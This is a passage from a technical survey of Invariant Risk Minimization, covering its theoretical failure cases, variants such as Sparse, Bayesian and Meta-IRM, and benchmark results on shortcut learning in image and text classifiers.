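where $\tilde\mu$ is a constant. This is one linear equation per environment, with $d_e+1$ unknowns counting $\tilde\mu$. A nonzero solution always exists when there are at most $d_e$ equations.

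Suppose two spurious features have noise of variance 1, with means $(2,1)$ in one training environment and $(1,2)$ in the other (these numbers are illustrative, not published results). Neither feature is stable, but their sum has mean 3 in both environments. Suppose also that there is one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and that the two labels are equally common. The invariant predictor is wrong 15.9% of the time, while the predictor that also uses the sum is wrong 0.95% of the time. By symmetry, ERM gives the two spurious features equal weights, so it learns the second predictor. This predictor already satisfies IRM's constraint, so IRM changes nothing. In a test environment with means $(-2,-1)$, it is wrong 93% of the time.

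*Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021) calls such combinations pseudo-invariant features. The relation between the sum and the label is the same in both training environments, so even a better measure of invariance could not detect the problem. V-REx also fails to detect it because the losses are equal in both environments.

A third environment with means $(2,2)$ would exclude the sum, but any number of environments whose means add up to 3, such as $(3,0)$, would not. The condition $E>d_e$ is therefore only a minimum, and the environments also have to differ in ways that exclude features like the sum.

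Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor using *only* spurious features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer mistakes than the invariant predictor. When the labels are equally common, it makes fewer mistakes in every environment where the pseudo-invariant feature has a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation than the invariant features have together. In the small example, these ratios are 2.12 and 1 respectively, and using the sum alone gives an error of 1.7%.

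For linear problems, Arjovsky and colleagues had already shown that roughly $d-k+d/k$ environments are enough, where $d$ is the input dimension and $k$ is the rank of the representation. If the input consists only of 10 invariant and 100 spurious features, this bound is 111 environments, compared with 101 for Rosenfeld and colleagues. If the same features are embedded in an image of 10,000 pixels, the older bound rises to 10,990 and the newer one stays at 101. Most data sets have far fewer environments than either bound. Camelyon17 has three training hospitals, so if it followed this model, IRM could exclude at most two spurious dimensions.

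How serious this is depends on the number of spurious dimensions, which nobody can count in real images, and on which environments appear later. Colored MNIST has one spurious dimension, so two environments are enough. A pseudo-invariant combination does harm only in environments where its relation to the label no longer holds, but under the model, $\mu_e$ can change in any way. If the two features in the example always moved in opposite directions, their sum would be an invariant feature worth keeping.

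### A predictor that changes its behaviour outside the training data

For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that is almost perfectly invariant in training. They draw a ball around the spurious mean of each class in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of that class's examples. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls, but both the invariant and the spurious features outside them. The classifier on top has the weights that ERM would choose.

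The fraction of training examples outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon=\exp\left\{-d_e\min\big(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2\big)/8\right\},$$

where $\epsilon>1$ sets the size of the balls. With 100 spurious dimensions and $\epsilon=2$, fewer than four training examples in a million lie outside. The penalty shrinks with the square of this fraction, here about $10^{-11}$, times a factor that grows with the number of dimensions and the size of the means. Telling this predictor from the invariant one would take a number of examples that grows exponentially with $d_e$.

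In a new environment whose spurious means are far from all the training means, almost every example falls outside the balls and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious features there also point strongly enough towards the wrong label, the predictor misclassifies nearly 97.5% of examples or more.

Replacing IRMv1's penalty with the one from Khezeli and colleagues makes little difference. They show that the Gram matrix of this representation is badly conditioned, since the spurious features are almost always zero. But refitting the classifier can reduce the risk only on examples outside the balls. The excess risk therefore shrinks in proportion to $p_\epsilon$ instead of $p_\epsilon^2$, and is still a few millionths in this example.

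In the theorem, "far" means far enough from the centre of every ball that test examples almost never fall inside one. With 100 dimensions, noise of variance 1 and $\epsilon=2$, the balls have a radius of 14.1. If the new mean is 19.1 away from every centre, only about one test example in a million falls inside a ball. That distance is 1.9 standard deviations per dimension, which is plausible for two very different data sources. However, the two classes have opposite means, so there are balls around both $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$. If a test environment simply reverses the spurious features of a training environment, as Colored MNIST reverses colour, its examples fall inside the existing balls and the predictor ignores the spurious features. The theorem therefore covers a reversal only if it also moves the data away from the existing balls.

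The theorem also shows only that such a predictor exists, not that gradient descent would find one. Using spurious features on four examples in a million reduces the training loss by a negligible amount. A similar construction works against any method that relies only on training data, because two predictors can agree on every training input and differ everywhere else. The theorem does show that a small penalty alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

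Rosenfeld and colleagues go further and say that if the training distributions covered the whole space of environments, we could expect ERM or robust optimisation to do just as well as IRM. This holds for coverage of environments, but covering all the inputs is not enough. In the two-feature model, all four combinations of shape and colour occur in both training environments, so no input is unfamiliar. ERM still fails when the correlation between colour and label reverses, while the original IRM constraint still identifies shape. Kamath and colleagues similarly note that the counterexample relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them.

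### Adding an information bottleneck

The examples so far have label noise, and without it the IRM constraint can lose its force. Suppose that shape determines the label completely. Given both shape and colour, the label is then certain in every environment, so a representation that keeps colour satisfies the constraint as well as one that drops it. (With flexible networks, the penalty can also vanish simply because the training loss does.)

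An information bottleneck is a penalty on how much information the representation retains about the input. Among representations that satisfy the constraint and predict equally well, it favours the one that retains least. Ahuja and colleagues combined this idea with IRM in 2021 under the name IB-IRM. Li and colleagues proposed a similar method, IIB, which maximises

$$I(\Phi(X);Y)-\lambda\,I(Y;E\mid\Phi(X))-\beta\,I(X;\Phi(X)),$$

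where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and $E$ is here the index of the environment. The first term rewards predicting the label. To estimate the second, IIB trains two predictors on the same features and gives one of them the environment index as well. If the index improves its predictions, the features are not invariant. Both predictors can be nonlinear, so in principle this test would reject $(0.625,\,0.331)$, which IRMv1 accepts. The third term is the bottleneck.

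Li and colleagues report these test accuracies on CS-CMNIST, another synthetic task with coloured digits:

| Method | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ERM | 11.2 ± 0.3 |
| ERM with bottleneck | 58.5 ± 0.9 |
| IRM | 58.0 ± 0.9 |
| IB-IRM | 71.8 ± 0.7 |
| IIB without bottleneck | 66.9 ± 0.3 |
| IIB without invariance term | 69.5 ± 0.8 |
| IIB | 74.2 ± 4.8 |

The bottleneck adds almost 14 points to IRM and 47 to ERM, so on this task the bottleneck alone helps as much as the invariance penalty. IIB's lead over IB-IRM is within the error bars.

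Compression does not always remove pseudo-invariant features. Li and colleagues motivate it with a toy problem in which the predictor may use only one feature, and they argue that a pseudo-invariant feature alone could not minimise the training risk. This holds only if the invariant feature predicts better than the pseudo-invariant one. In the Gaussian example, the sum of the two spurious features is a single number with an error of 1.7%, against 15.9% for the invariant feature, so a bottleneck with room for only one of them would keep the sum.

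### When invariance carries over

Some assumption has to link the training environments to the unseen ones. Kamath and colleagues suppose that each environment corresponds to a value of some parameter, such as the reliability of colour, and ask what the invariances at a few values imply about the rest. Their counterexample shows that it is not enough for environments to vary continuously with the parameter. At first, shape is wrong 10% of the time while colour's error rate rises gradually from 0 to 30%. After that, colour's error rate stays fixed and shape's begins to change. Even infinitely many environments from the first range would not reveal that shape's error rate changes in the second.

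The result is much better if the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameter, such as polynomials, because the values of an analytic function on any small interval determine it everywhere. With finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two training environments are then enough for the original IRM constraint, because whatever is invariant in both is invariant in all. For the linear version behind IRMv1, the proof needs a set of training environments with positive volume, and therefore uncountably many. The two-feature model needs only two environments to determine all its zero-penalty predictors, but these include $(0.625,\,0.331)$, whose penalty is zero in every environment.

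Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that an exact solution of the IRM problem also minimises the worst-case risk under certain conditions. They divide the input into $X_1$ and $X_2$ and allow every environment in which the distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$ is the same. $X_2$ may have any relation to the label. There is no assumption of linearity or Gaussian noise, and the representation can be any continuous function. For the cross-entropy loss, the conditions are these:

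- Any representation that is invariant in the training environments is invariant in all environments.
- The training environments together cover all possible values of $X_1$.
- The representation has more dimensions than $X_1$.
- At every value of $X_1$, at least two labels are possible.

For the squared loss, a continuous density of $Y$ given $X_1$ replaces the condition on the labels.

The proof has two main steps. First, no predictor can have a lower worst-case risk than the best one based on $X_1$ alone, because some environments make $X_2$ independent of everything else and therefore useless. Second, a representation that is invariant in all environments can depend only on $X_1$. If it depended on $X_2$, one could construct two environments in which the same value of $X_2$ accompanies different labels, and the representation would not be invariant across them. This step fails when $X_1$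 determines the label, because the same value of $X_1$ cannot then be paired with different labels. The last condition in the list excludes exactly this case, in which the IRM constraint no longer rules out representations that depend on $X_2$.

The result depends mostly on the first condition, which assumes that training invariances carry over to unseen environments. The Gaussian example violates this condition whenever there are too few environments. The condition also fails if some region of the input space never occurs in training, since a continuous representation could then use $X_2$ in that region and ignore it everywhere else. The training data must therefore cover more than $X_1$. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that nobody has found sufficient conditions for it in their general setting. They also assume that the IRM problem has been solved exactly and leave open whether IRMv1 can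 do so.

Their result also needs a wide range of possible environments. Kamath and colleagues give an example with a narrower range, in which IRM can choose a predictor that does badly in unseen environments. Two inputs take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$, but the average label given both inputs varies, so an invariant predictor can use only one of them. The predictors $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ are both invariant, and IRM chooses the one with the lower training loss. A parameter $\theta$, between $-\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac13$, changes how often $X_2$ is zero. The loss of $0.3X_1$ is always 0.47, while the loss of $0.3X_2$ is $0.47+0.09\,\theta$. If $\theta$ is negative in all training environments, IRM chooses $0.3X_2$, whose loss approaches 0.5, the loss of a constant output of zero, as $\theta$ rises towards $\tfrac13$.

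## Large networks and limited data

A network with enough parameters can fit every training example, including those with noisy labels. The IRMv1 penalty is then close to zero whichever features the network used. This failure arises when the dataset is small relative to the network, unlike the failures in the last section, which persist with unlimited data.

### A network that fits every example

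With the logistic loss, an example with margin $z$ contributes $z\,\ell'(z)=-z/(1+e^z)$ to its environment's scale gradient. The exponential grows much faster than $z$, so this contribution tends to zero as the margin grows. The table shows what happens when every example in an environment has the same margin:

| Margin | Loss | Squared scale gradient | Penalty at λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.072 | 723 |
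| 3 | 0.049 | 0.020 | 202 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0000002 | 0.002 |

On Colored MNIST, the best predictor that uses only shape has a loss of 0.562 and no penalty. A network with a margin of 10 on every training image has a combined loss and penalty of about 0.002, so it does far better on the IRMv1 objective, even if it relies on colour and has memorised the exceptions.

A network that classifies every training example correctly has no best output scale, because larger outputs always lower the logistic loss. Kamath and colleagues therefore relax the definition of invariance for such cases, requiring only that, for any tolerance, some classifier comes within that tolerance of the best loss in all environments. A representation that separates the two classes perfectly, in the same way in every training environment, meets this requirement even if it contains colour.

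A network can memorise labels despite a strong penalty. The penalty in the table is enormous at a margin of 1, but the margins don't have to rise together. Suppose the network gets a share $q$ of an environment's images wrong and all its outputs have size $\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$. The contributions of the correctly and incorrectly classified images to the scale gradient then cancel exactly. As the network memorises more labels, $q$ falls and the outputs can grow to match, keeping the penalty at zero throughout.

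A little memorisation is enough to do damage. In Colored MNIST, colour disagrees with the label on 2,500 of the 25,000 images in one training environment and on 5,000 in the other. If a network follows colour and memorises 2,500 of the exceptions in the second environment, it is wrong on 10% of the images in each. With outputs of size $\ln 9\approx2.2$, both scale gradients are zero and the training loss is 0.325. Memorising 5% of the training set has hidden the difference between the environments from the penalty, and the network is still wrong on 90% of test images when colour reverses. (These figures and the later ones for the two-feature model are worked examples, not published results.)

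The usual Colored MNIST experiment shows little of this because its labels are noisy and its network is small. Even the best rule based on shape and colour gets 7,500 labels wrong, so a network would have to memorise at least that many to fit every label. The original network, which has a single hidden layer, memorised only a small part of them under ERM. Without label noise, this memorisation would be unnecessary. The training loss could then approach zero, and the penalty would approach zero with it.

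Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, varied the size of the network. They trained networks with three hidden layers on 50,000 Colored MNIST images and measured accuracy with reversed colours:

| Units per hidden layer | ERM (%) | IRMv1 (%) | Sparse IRM (%) | ERM without the spurious feature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 14.87 | 59.80 | 63.49 | 72.62 |
| 160 | 20.16 | 68.50 | 69.95 | 72.94 |
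| 256 | 21.27 | 66.09 | 71.06 | 73.00 |
| 390 | 22.44 | 63.24 | 72.48 | 73.01 |
| 512 | 22.85 | 61.86 | 73.10 | 74.17 |
| 640 | 22.57 | 60.21 | 73.61 | 74.52 |

IRMv1's test accuracy peaks at 160 units and then falls by more than eight points as the network widens, while its training accuracy keeps rising. With 20,000 training images, test accuracy falls by 27 points between 160 and 640 units. ERM improves slightly with width, so width alone is not harmful here.

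### Sparse IRM and Bayesian IRM

Zhou and colleagues explain the decline with a linear model. Its inputs are invariant features, spurious features and pure noise, and a binary mask selects which of them the model can use. If there are more features than training examples, a model that uses all of them can fit every label exactly. Its squared loss and penalty are then both zero, so the correct mask cannot do better. If the spurious and noise features alone outnumber the examples, a model with no invariant features can also reach zero on both. This holds for any set of environments, so collecting more varied ones would not help unless the number of examples also rose above the number of features.

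Sparse IRM limits how much of the network training can use by giving each weight an on-off switch and keeping the expected number of switches that are on below a limit $K$. Training adjusts the weights and the probability that each switch is on together, using a standard approximation that makes random on-off choices differentiable. The limit applies from the first step, whereas an earlier method, MRM, trains the full network first and prunes it afterwards. When MRM starts pruning, the network may already rely on spurious features, and pruning may discard the invariant ones.

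Zhou and colleagues prove that, in the linear model, the correct mask has the lowest objective of all masks within the budget, with high probability. The proof assumes that $K$ equals the number of invariant features and that the number of examples exceeds a constant plus a multiple of the logarithm of the total number of features. Multiplying the number of noise features by a thousand would therefore add only a fixed number to the examples required. Nobody knows the number of invariant features in a real task, but Zhou and colleagues say that their results were not sensitive to $K$.

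Sparsity does not work by itself. At 640 units, sparse ERM reached 23.51% accuracy, about the same as ordinary ERM. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether colour had gone from the hidden layers, which gives more direct evidence than accuracy does. They trained a second small network to predict colour from the first network's features, using images where colour and label were unrelated. Its predictions were correct 89.2% of the time with IRMv1 features, 83.4% with MRM features and 50.0%, chance level, with Sparse IRM features.

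They also tested ResNet-18, a standard image network with over ten million parameters, on two tasks with the same design as Colored MNIST. In Colored Object the spurious feature is the background, and in CIFARMNIST it is a digit shown along with a photograph:

| Method | Colored Object (%) | CIFARMNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.6 ± 0.5 | 39.5 ± 0.4 |
| IRMv1 | 72.5 ± 2.3 | 51.3 ± 3.0 |
| MRM | 58.4 ± 0.9 | 56.7 ± 2.3 |
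| Bayesian IRM | 78.1 ± 0.6 | 59.3 ± 0.8 |
| Sparse IRM | 87.4 ± 0.6 | 63.9 ± 0.4 |
| ERM without the spurious feature | 87.9 ± 0.3 | 83.7 ± 1.5 |

Sparse IRM nearly closes the gap on the first task but leaves almost 20 points on the second.

Bayesian IRM, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2022, also targets overfitting. For each environment, it replaces the single best classifier with a posterior distribution, which gives each possible classifier a probability given the data. It then encourages these distributions to agree across environments. A small sample leaves many classifiers plausible, so chance differences between environments should affect the distributions less than they affect the single best classifiers. In the table, Bayesian IRM improves on IRMv1 by 5.6 and 8.0 points.

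Later results for Bayesian IRM are less impressive. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) used it to train ResNet-18 on four other image data sets. Average accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 68.2% for IRMv1. They mention Sparse IRM as a way to use IRMv1 with large networks, but did not test it.

### Low loss and similar environments

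Yoshida and Slavakis also give a general inequality between training loss and penalty. Suppose that the risk is never negative, and that the derivative of the risk with respect to the dummy classifier changes at a rate of at most $L$. Their Theorem 3.1 says that if the training risks add up to at most $\delta$, then

$$G_e^2\le 2L\delta\quad\text{in every training environment}.$$

One gradient step of size $1/L$ on the dummy classifier would lower the risk by at least $G_e^2/(2L)$. Since the risk starts at $\delta$ or less and cannot fall below zero, $G_e^2$ cannot exceed $2L\delta$.

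Yoshida and Slavakis conclude that IRMv1 can accept a spurious feature when the training environments are very similar and the feature already gives a low loss. But the inequality bounds the squared scale gradient using only the loss, so it holds equally for very different environments. The bound is also loose when the loss is moderate. For the ERM predictor in the two-feature model with Colored MNIST rates, the bound is about 0.5, while the actual value is 0.0018. Similar environments do weaken the penalty, but because they shrink the scale gradients directly. Halving the difference in colour's reliability between environments halves these gradients at the ERM solution, so the penalty there falls to a quarter.

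Their remedy, distribution extrapolation, borrows an idea from the work that introduced V-REx. Because a risk is an average over the data, weighted sums of risks describe mixtures of environments, and negative weights can describe environments outside the training range. Suppose colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. Weighting their risks by 2 and −1 gives the risk in an environment where colour is always correct, and weights of −1 and 2 give the risk in one where it is correct 70% of the time.

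The IRMv1 penalty cannot be extrapolated in this way because it squares an average. Yoshida and Slavakis therefore square each example's contribution before averaging:

$$J_e=\text{mean}_e\big[(\ell'(z)\,z)^2\big].$$

They build two penalties from this quantity. The first, mm-IRMv1, is the largest weighted sum of the $J_e$ when the weights must add up to 1 and can be negative, down to a chosen limit. For two environments and a limit of −1, this is twice the larger $J_e$ minus the smaller. The second, v-IRMv1, adds up the $J_e$ and penalises their variance across environments.

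$J_e$ equals $G_e^2$ plus the variance of the individual contributions, so it is positive even for a perfectly invariant predictor. For the best shape-only predictor on Colored MNIST, it is 0.226. It approaches zero only if the outputs are close to zero or the network fits every example with a large margin. A network can therefore still reduce the new penalties by memorising the training data, and the penalties can also push its outputs to zero.

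With the λ of 1,000,000 used on Colored MNIST, a zero output would have a far lower objective than the shape-only predictor, but the trained networks don't seem to have ended there. A network with zero outputs has a confidence of 50%, so at v-IRMv1's accuracy of 68.1%, the average gap between confidence and accuracy would be about 18 points. The reported gap is 10.5. The good results may therefore be partly due to where training stops, as well as to the objective.

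The first test is a version of Example 1 with five causes and five effects, in which each cause should get a weight of 1 and each effect a weight of 0. The training environments differ only in a noise scale. Each cell gives the mean squared error of the weights on causes and then on effects, averaged over three runs:

| Noise scales | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.487 / 0.205 | 0.414 / 0.218 | 0.218 / 0.131 |
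| 0.2 and 1 | 0.798 / 0.464 | 0.503 / 0.360 | 0.222 / 0.206 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.418 / 0.686 | 1.151 / 0.581 | 1.006 / 0.564 |

All three methods get worse as the environments become more alike. The new penalties help, but none of the methods has found the causes in the last row, since a model that gave every cause a weight of zero would score 1 on the first measure. Using five environments with scales from 0.1 to 0.5 did not solve the problem either. The error on causes was 1.179 for IRMv1 and 0.736 for mm-IRMv1.

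The image experiments use ResNet-18 and again three runs. Colored FashionMNIST replaces the digits with items of clothing. These are test accuracies in percent:

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 28.4 | 76.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 |
| IRMv1 | 64.7 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 58.4 | 68.2 |
| v-IRMv1 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 58.4 | 69.3 |
| mm-IRMv1 | 66.8 | 73.5 | 72.7 | 59.0 | 68.0 |
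| Bayesian IRM | 66.5 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Bayesian IRM with v penalty | 69.0 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 56.6 | 69.5 |

Most of the gain from the v penalty comes from Colored MNIST, and no method beats ERM on PACS. For the two coloured tasks, Yoshida and Slavakis selected models using data from the test environment. They suggest that mm-IRMv1 does worse on large networks because the environment with the largest $J_e$ can change from one step to the next, which makes the gradient change abruptly.

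During the last 50 epochs on Colored MNIST, IRMv1's penalty was close to zero, but its test accuracy was lower than that of both new methods, whose penalties stayed higher. A low training penalty was therefore a poor guide to OOD accuracy. Network size had little effect in these experiments. IRMv1 reached 65.7 ± 1.6% with a three-layer network of 0.3 million parameters and 64.7 ± 0.5% with ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million. Zhou and colleagues found a much steeper decline over a narrower range of sizes, so the harm from a large network must also depend on other details of training.

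### Estimating the penalty from a sample

Limited data also cause trouble for networks that memorise nothing. A batch of $n$ images gives an estimate $\hat G_e$ of the scale gradient, with random error. If the individual contributions have variance $\sigma_e^2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat G_e^2]=G_e^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}.$$

Squaring the estimate makes the penalty too large on average. For the invariant predictor $(0.5,0)$ in the two-feature model, the true penalty is zero and $\sigma_e^2$ is 0.1875. In batches of 64, the squared estimate averages 0.0029. At λ = 10,000, this adds 29 to a loss of 0.375. With fewer than about 27 images per batch, the invariant predictor gets a larger average penalty than the ERM predictor.

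Training on the biased estimate also favours two wrong solutions, collapse and memorisation. With the squared loss, an example contributes $f(f-Y)$, which is zero if the output $f$ is zero (collapse) or exactly equals the label $Y$ (memorisation).

Arjovsky and colleagues remove the bias by multiplying estimates of the scale gradient from two separate half-batches, whose errors are unrelated. However, the product can be negative. Splitting also does not help once a network has memorised the training set, because the scale gradients are then close to zero in both halves.

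Kamath and colleagues point out that even when the penalty is calculated exactly on the whole training set, a predictor that is invariant in the population may not be invariant on the sample, because the sample's correlations differ slightly from the population's. They take three environments in which shape predicts the wrong label 25% of the time and colour does so 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. To imitate sampling noise, they change shape's error rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% and colour's to 10.5%, 19.5% and 30.2%. Requiring all scale gradients to be zero gives the invariant predictor under the original rates, but under the altered rates it gives the predictor that always outputs zero.

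A change of half a percentage point in shape's error rate is one standard error with 7,500 images, so this is a realistic amount of noise. IRMv1 with a moderate λ tolerates it. As Kamath and colleagues raise λ, the solution for the altered rates stays close to the solution for the exact rates, then abruptly drops to zero. In the two-feature model, this happens at a λ of roughly 10,000, well within the range people use. Kamath and colleagues suggest increasing λ with the sample size at a suitable rate. The squared sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so four times as many images would allow a λ about four times as large.

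### Meta-IRM

Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, replace the squared-gradient penalty with a technique from meta-learning, which trains a model so that it adapts well to new tasks. For each training environment $i$, Meta-IRM takes a trial gradient step, $\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla R^i(\theta)$, and measures the loss of the adapted network in the *other* environments. It then changes the original parameters $\theta$ to reduce

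$$\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}R^j(\theta_i')+\lambda\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of these losses. To first order in the size of the trial step,

$$R^j(\theta_i')\approx R^j(\theta)-\alpha\,\nabla R^i(\theta)\cdot\nabla R^j(\theta).$$

The objective is therefore low where the loss is low and where a step that helps one environment also helps the others.

This only approximates the original two-level IRM problem, although Bae and colleagues describe it as solving that problem without simplifying it. One or a few trial steps do not find the best classifier for an environment, and they change every layer, though the last layer changes most. Memorisation also remains a loophole in principle, because all these losses are close to zero if the network fits every training example. The stopping rule gives some protection by ending training when the losses on held-out images from the training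 environments are nearly equal. A network that has memorised exceptions to colour will still make more mistakes on new images from the environment where colour is less reliable.

They tested the method with a small network on Colored MNIST, first with the usual number of images and then with half as many. The accuracies are for reversed colours, over ten runs:

| Method | 25,000 images per environment (%) | 12,500 images per environment (%) |
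|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 66.9 ± 2.5 | 58.5 ± 2.5 |
| V-REx | 68.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 1.4 |
| Meta-IRM | 70.4 ± 0.9 | 68.3 ± 2.3 |

Halving the data reduced IRMv1's accuracy by eight points and Meta-IRM's by two. With 6,250 images per environment, IRMv1 and V-REx behaved even more like ERM, while Meta-IRM's accuracy still depended little on the reliability of colour. The IRMv1 penalty was close to zero at all three sample sizes, although accuracy fell. When Bae and colleagues gave the two training environments slightly different rates of label noise, as sampling error would, Meta-IRM also performed better.

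Removing or changing parts of the method lowered accuracy. It fell to 64.2% without the standard deviation term, and to 59.1% with an approximation that saves computation by ignoring second derivatives. It fell to 13.6% when the trial step and the loss used the same environment, which leaves almost nothing to encourage invariance. These tests do not isolate the effect of the stopping rule.

Meta-IRM and IRMv1 both reached about 62% accuracy on sentences from film reviews when the final punctuation mark was the spurious feature and a quarter of the labels were wrong. Without label noise, Meta-IRM reached 73.0% and IRMv1 67.4%.

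In the last test, the images contain a second spurious feature, a small patch in one of two corners. Colour is wrong 10% of the time in the first training environment and 20% in the second, and these rates are reversed for the patch. Both are wrong 90% of the time in the test environment. IRMv1 scored 13.4 ± 0.3% there, V-REx 13.5 ± 0.3% and Meta-IRM 54.5 ± 4.0%.

This result is hard to interpret because a predictor can be invariant in training while using only the spurious features. The two features swap error rates between the environments, so in each environment both are right on 72% of the images, exactly one is right on 26%, and both are wrong on 2%. A predictor that gives them equal weight is therefore invariant in training, like the pseudo-invariant sum in the last section, and it predicts the labels better than shape does. An exact solver of the original IRM problem would return such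 a predictor, which would fail the test. Meta-IRM avoided it, but its accuracy was only 58.1% even where both spurious features were wrong just 10% of the time, so it had not learned shape well either. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Yoshida and Slavakis included Meta-IRM in their comparisons.

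## Results on benchmarks and real tasks

The first large comparisons of IRM with ERM date from 2021 and gave little reason to prefer IRM. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, introduced DomainBed, a shared test bed for image classifiers on data from unfamiliar sources. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of ERM with balanced sampling had a better average on DomainBed than the best specialised methods of the time. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues included IRM in their first tests on WILDS, and Grunenwald and colleagues summarise the results as showing no consistent advantage over ordinary training. Lopez-Paz now calls the evidence for IRM limited.

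ERM pre-training has since raised IRMv1's scores on several WILDS tasks, so those first numbers are out of date. But both benchmarks mostly use the divisions that came with the data as environments, and a spurious feature may not change between them. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) found this problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM helped little when the environments were the genres of a text collection, but did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

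### Shortcuts planted in text

Grunenwald and colleagues also build their environments deliberately, and ask whether the origin of a shortcut matters. A frozen DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, turns each text into 768 numbers. ERM and IRMv1 train only a linear layer on top, so both have the same features available and differ only in the objective.

To create a shortcut caused by the label, they insert a neutral word before common function words throughout the text. In book reviews to be classified as helpful or unhelpful, for example, the word is "moon" or "sun". It matches the label in 70% of the texts in one training environment, 90% in the other and none in the test. They also flip 20% of the training labels. For confounding, a hidden variable changes some of the labels and also determines the inserted word, which matches the variable 99% and 90% of the time in the two training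 environments and never in the test. For selection bias, they choose which texts to keep so that an existing property, such as length, matches the label in 70% and 90% of the training cases and none of the test cases.

With λ = 100 and three runs per setting, the test accuracies for ERM and IRMv1 were:

| Origin of the shortcut | Amazon reviews, helpfulness (%) | AG News, topic (%) | IMDB, film genre (%) |
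|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRMv1 outperforms ERM in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. The smallest improvement is for confounding on IMDB, where the hidden variable overrides fewer labels than on the other two data sets. The text is therefore more predictive of the label relative to the inserted word, and ERM benefits less from relying on the word.

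The benefit of IRM is less certain under confounding than under the other two mechanisms. In a separate search over λ, ERM had a higher OOD accuracy than IRMv1 under confounding on every data set, at all four levels of label noise and all four values of λ. On Amazon reviews with 20% noise, for instance, ERM scored 75.2% and IRMv1 72.3% at λ = 100. These results contradict Grunenwald and colleagues' statement that every IRM variant consistently beat ERM. The search averages over two strengths of the shortcut, which may account for part of the difference from the main table.

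In the same search, whether IRMv1 beat ERM depended on label noise. With the label-generated shortcut on AG News and no noise, ERM reached 80.7% and IRMv1 73.3%. With 25% of the labels flipped, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRMv1 rose to 80.5%. As in Colored MNIST, the noise weakens only the invariant feature. IRM may have nothing to correct when the labels are clean and the invariant feature is strong.

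IRMv1's advantage also comes entirely from the reversal. On held-out texts from the training environments, ERM was 2.2 to 11.7 points more accurate. Setting these losses against the gains in the table, IRMv1 has the higher expected accuracy only if the chance of a complete reversal exceeds some threshold, which ranges from 4% to 36% across the nine cases. (This is a calculation from the published accuracies, and it ignores partial reversals.)

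### How far the environments have to differ

Following Choe, Ham and Park (2020), Grunenwald and colleagues measured how much the training environments differed by the gap in the strength of the spurious correlation. They held the average reliability of the shortcut at 85% for label-generated features and selection bias, and varied the gap. With a gap of 20 points, for example, the shortcut was 75% reliable in one environment and 95% in the other. OOD accuracy tended to rise with the gap, and they report that even a small gap was often enough for IRM to start reducing reliance on the shortcut.

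The two-feature model, where colour is also right 85% of the time on average, suggests a harsher limit. Similar environments weaken the penalty, so the λ above which the IRMv1 objective prefers the invariant predictor to the ERM predictor grows quickly as the gap narrows:

| Gap between environments | Required λ |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 22 |
| 10 points | 87 |
| 5 points | 350 |
| 1 point | 8,700 |

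At λ = 100 and a gap of five points, the minimum has a loading of roughly 0.48 on colour and 0.42 on shape. The sign of the output would still follow colour, so accuracy would not improve. But in real text, some passages give much stronger evidence than others, and a modest shift of weight away from the shortcut can change the predictions for those passages. Even so, a λ that works for one pair of environments can be far too small for a more similar pair.

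### Gender and actors' names

The shortcut in Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies, occurs naturally, unlike inserted words such as "moon" that have no bearing on the task. Some professions are mostly male and others mostly female, and names and pronouns reveal gender. Grunenwald and colleagues took ten pairs of professions, each with one typically male and one typically female, and resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other. They flipped a quarter of the training labels because most professions have such distinctive vocabulary that gender would otherwise have little influence on predictions. Every test biography describes someone of the minority gender in their profession.

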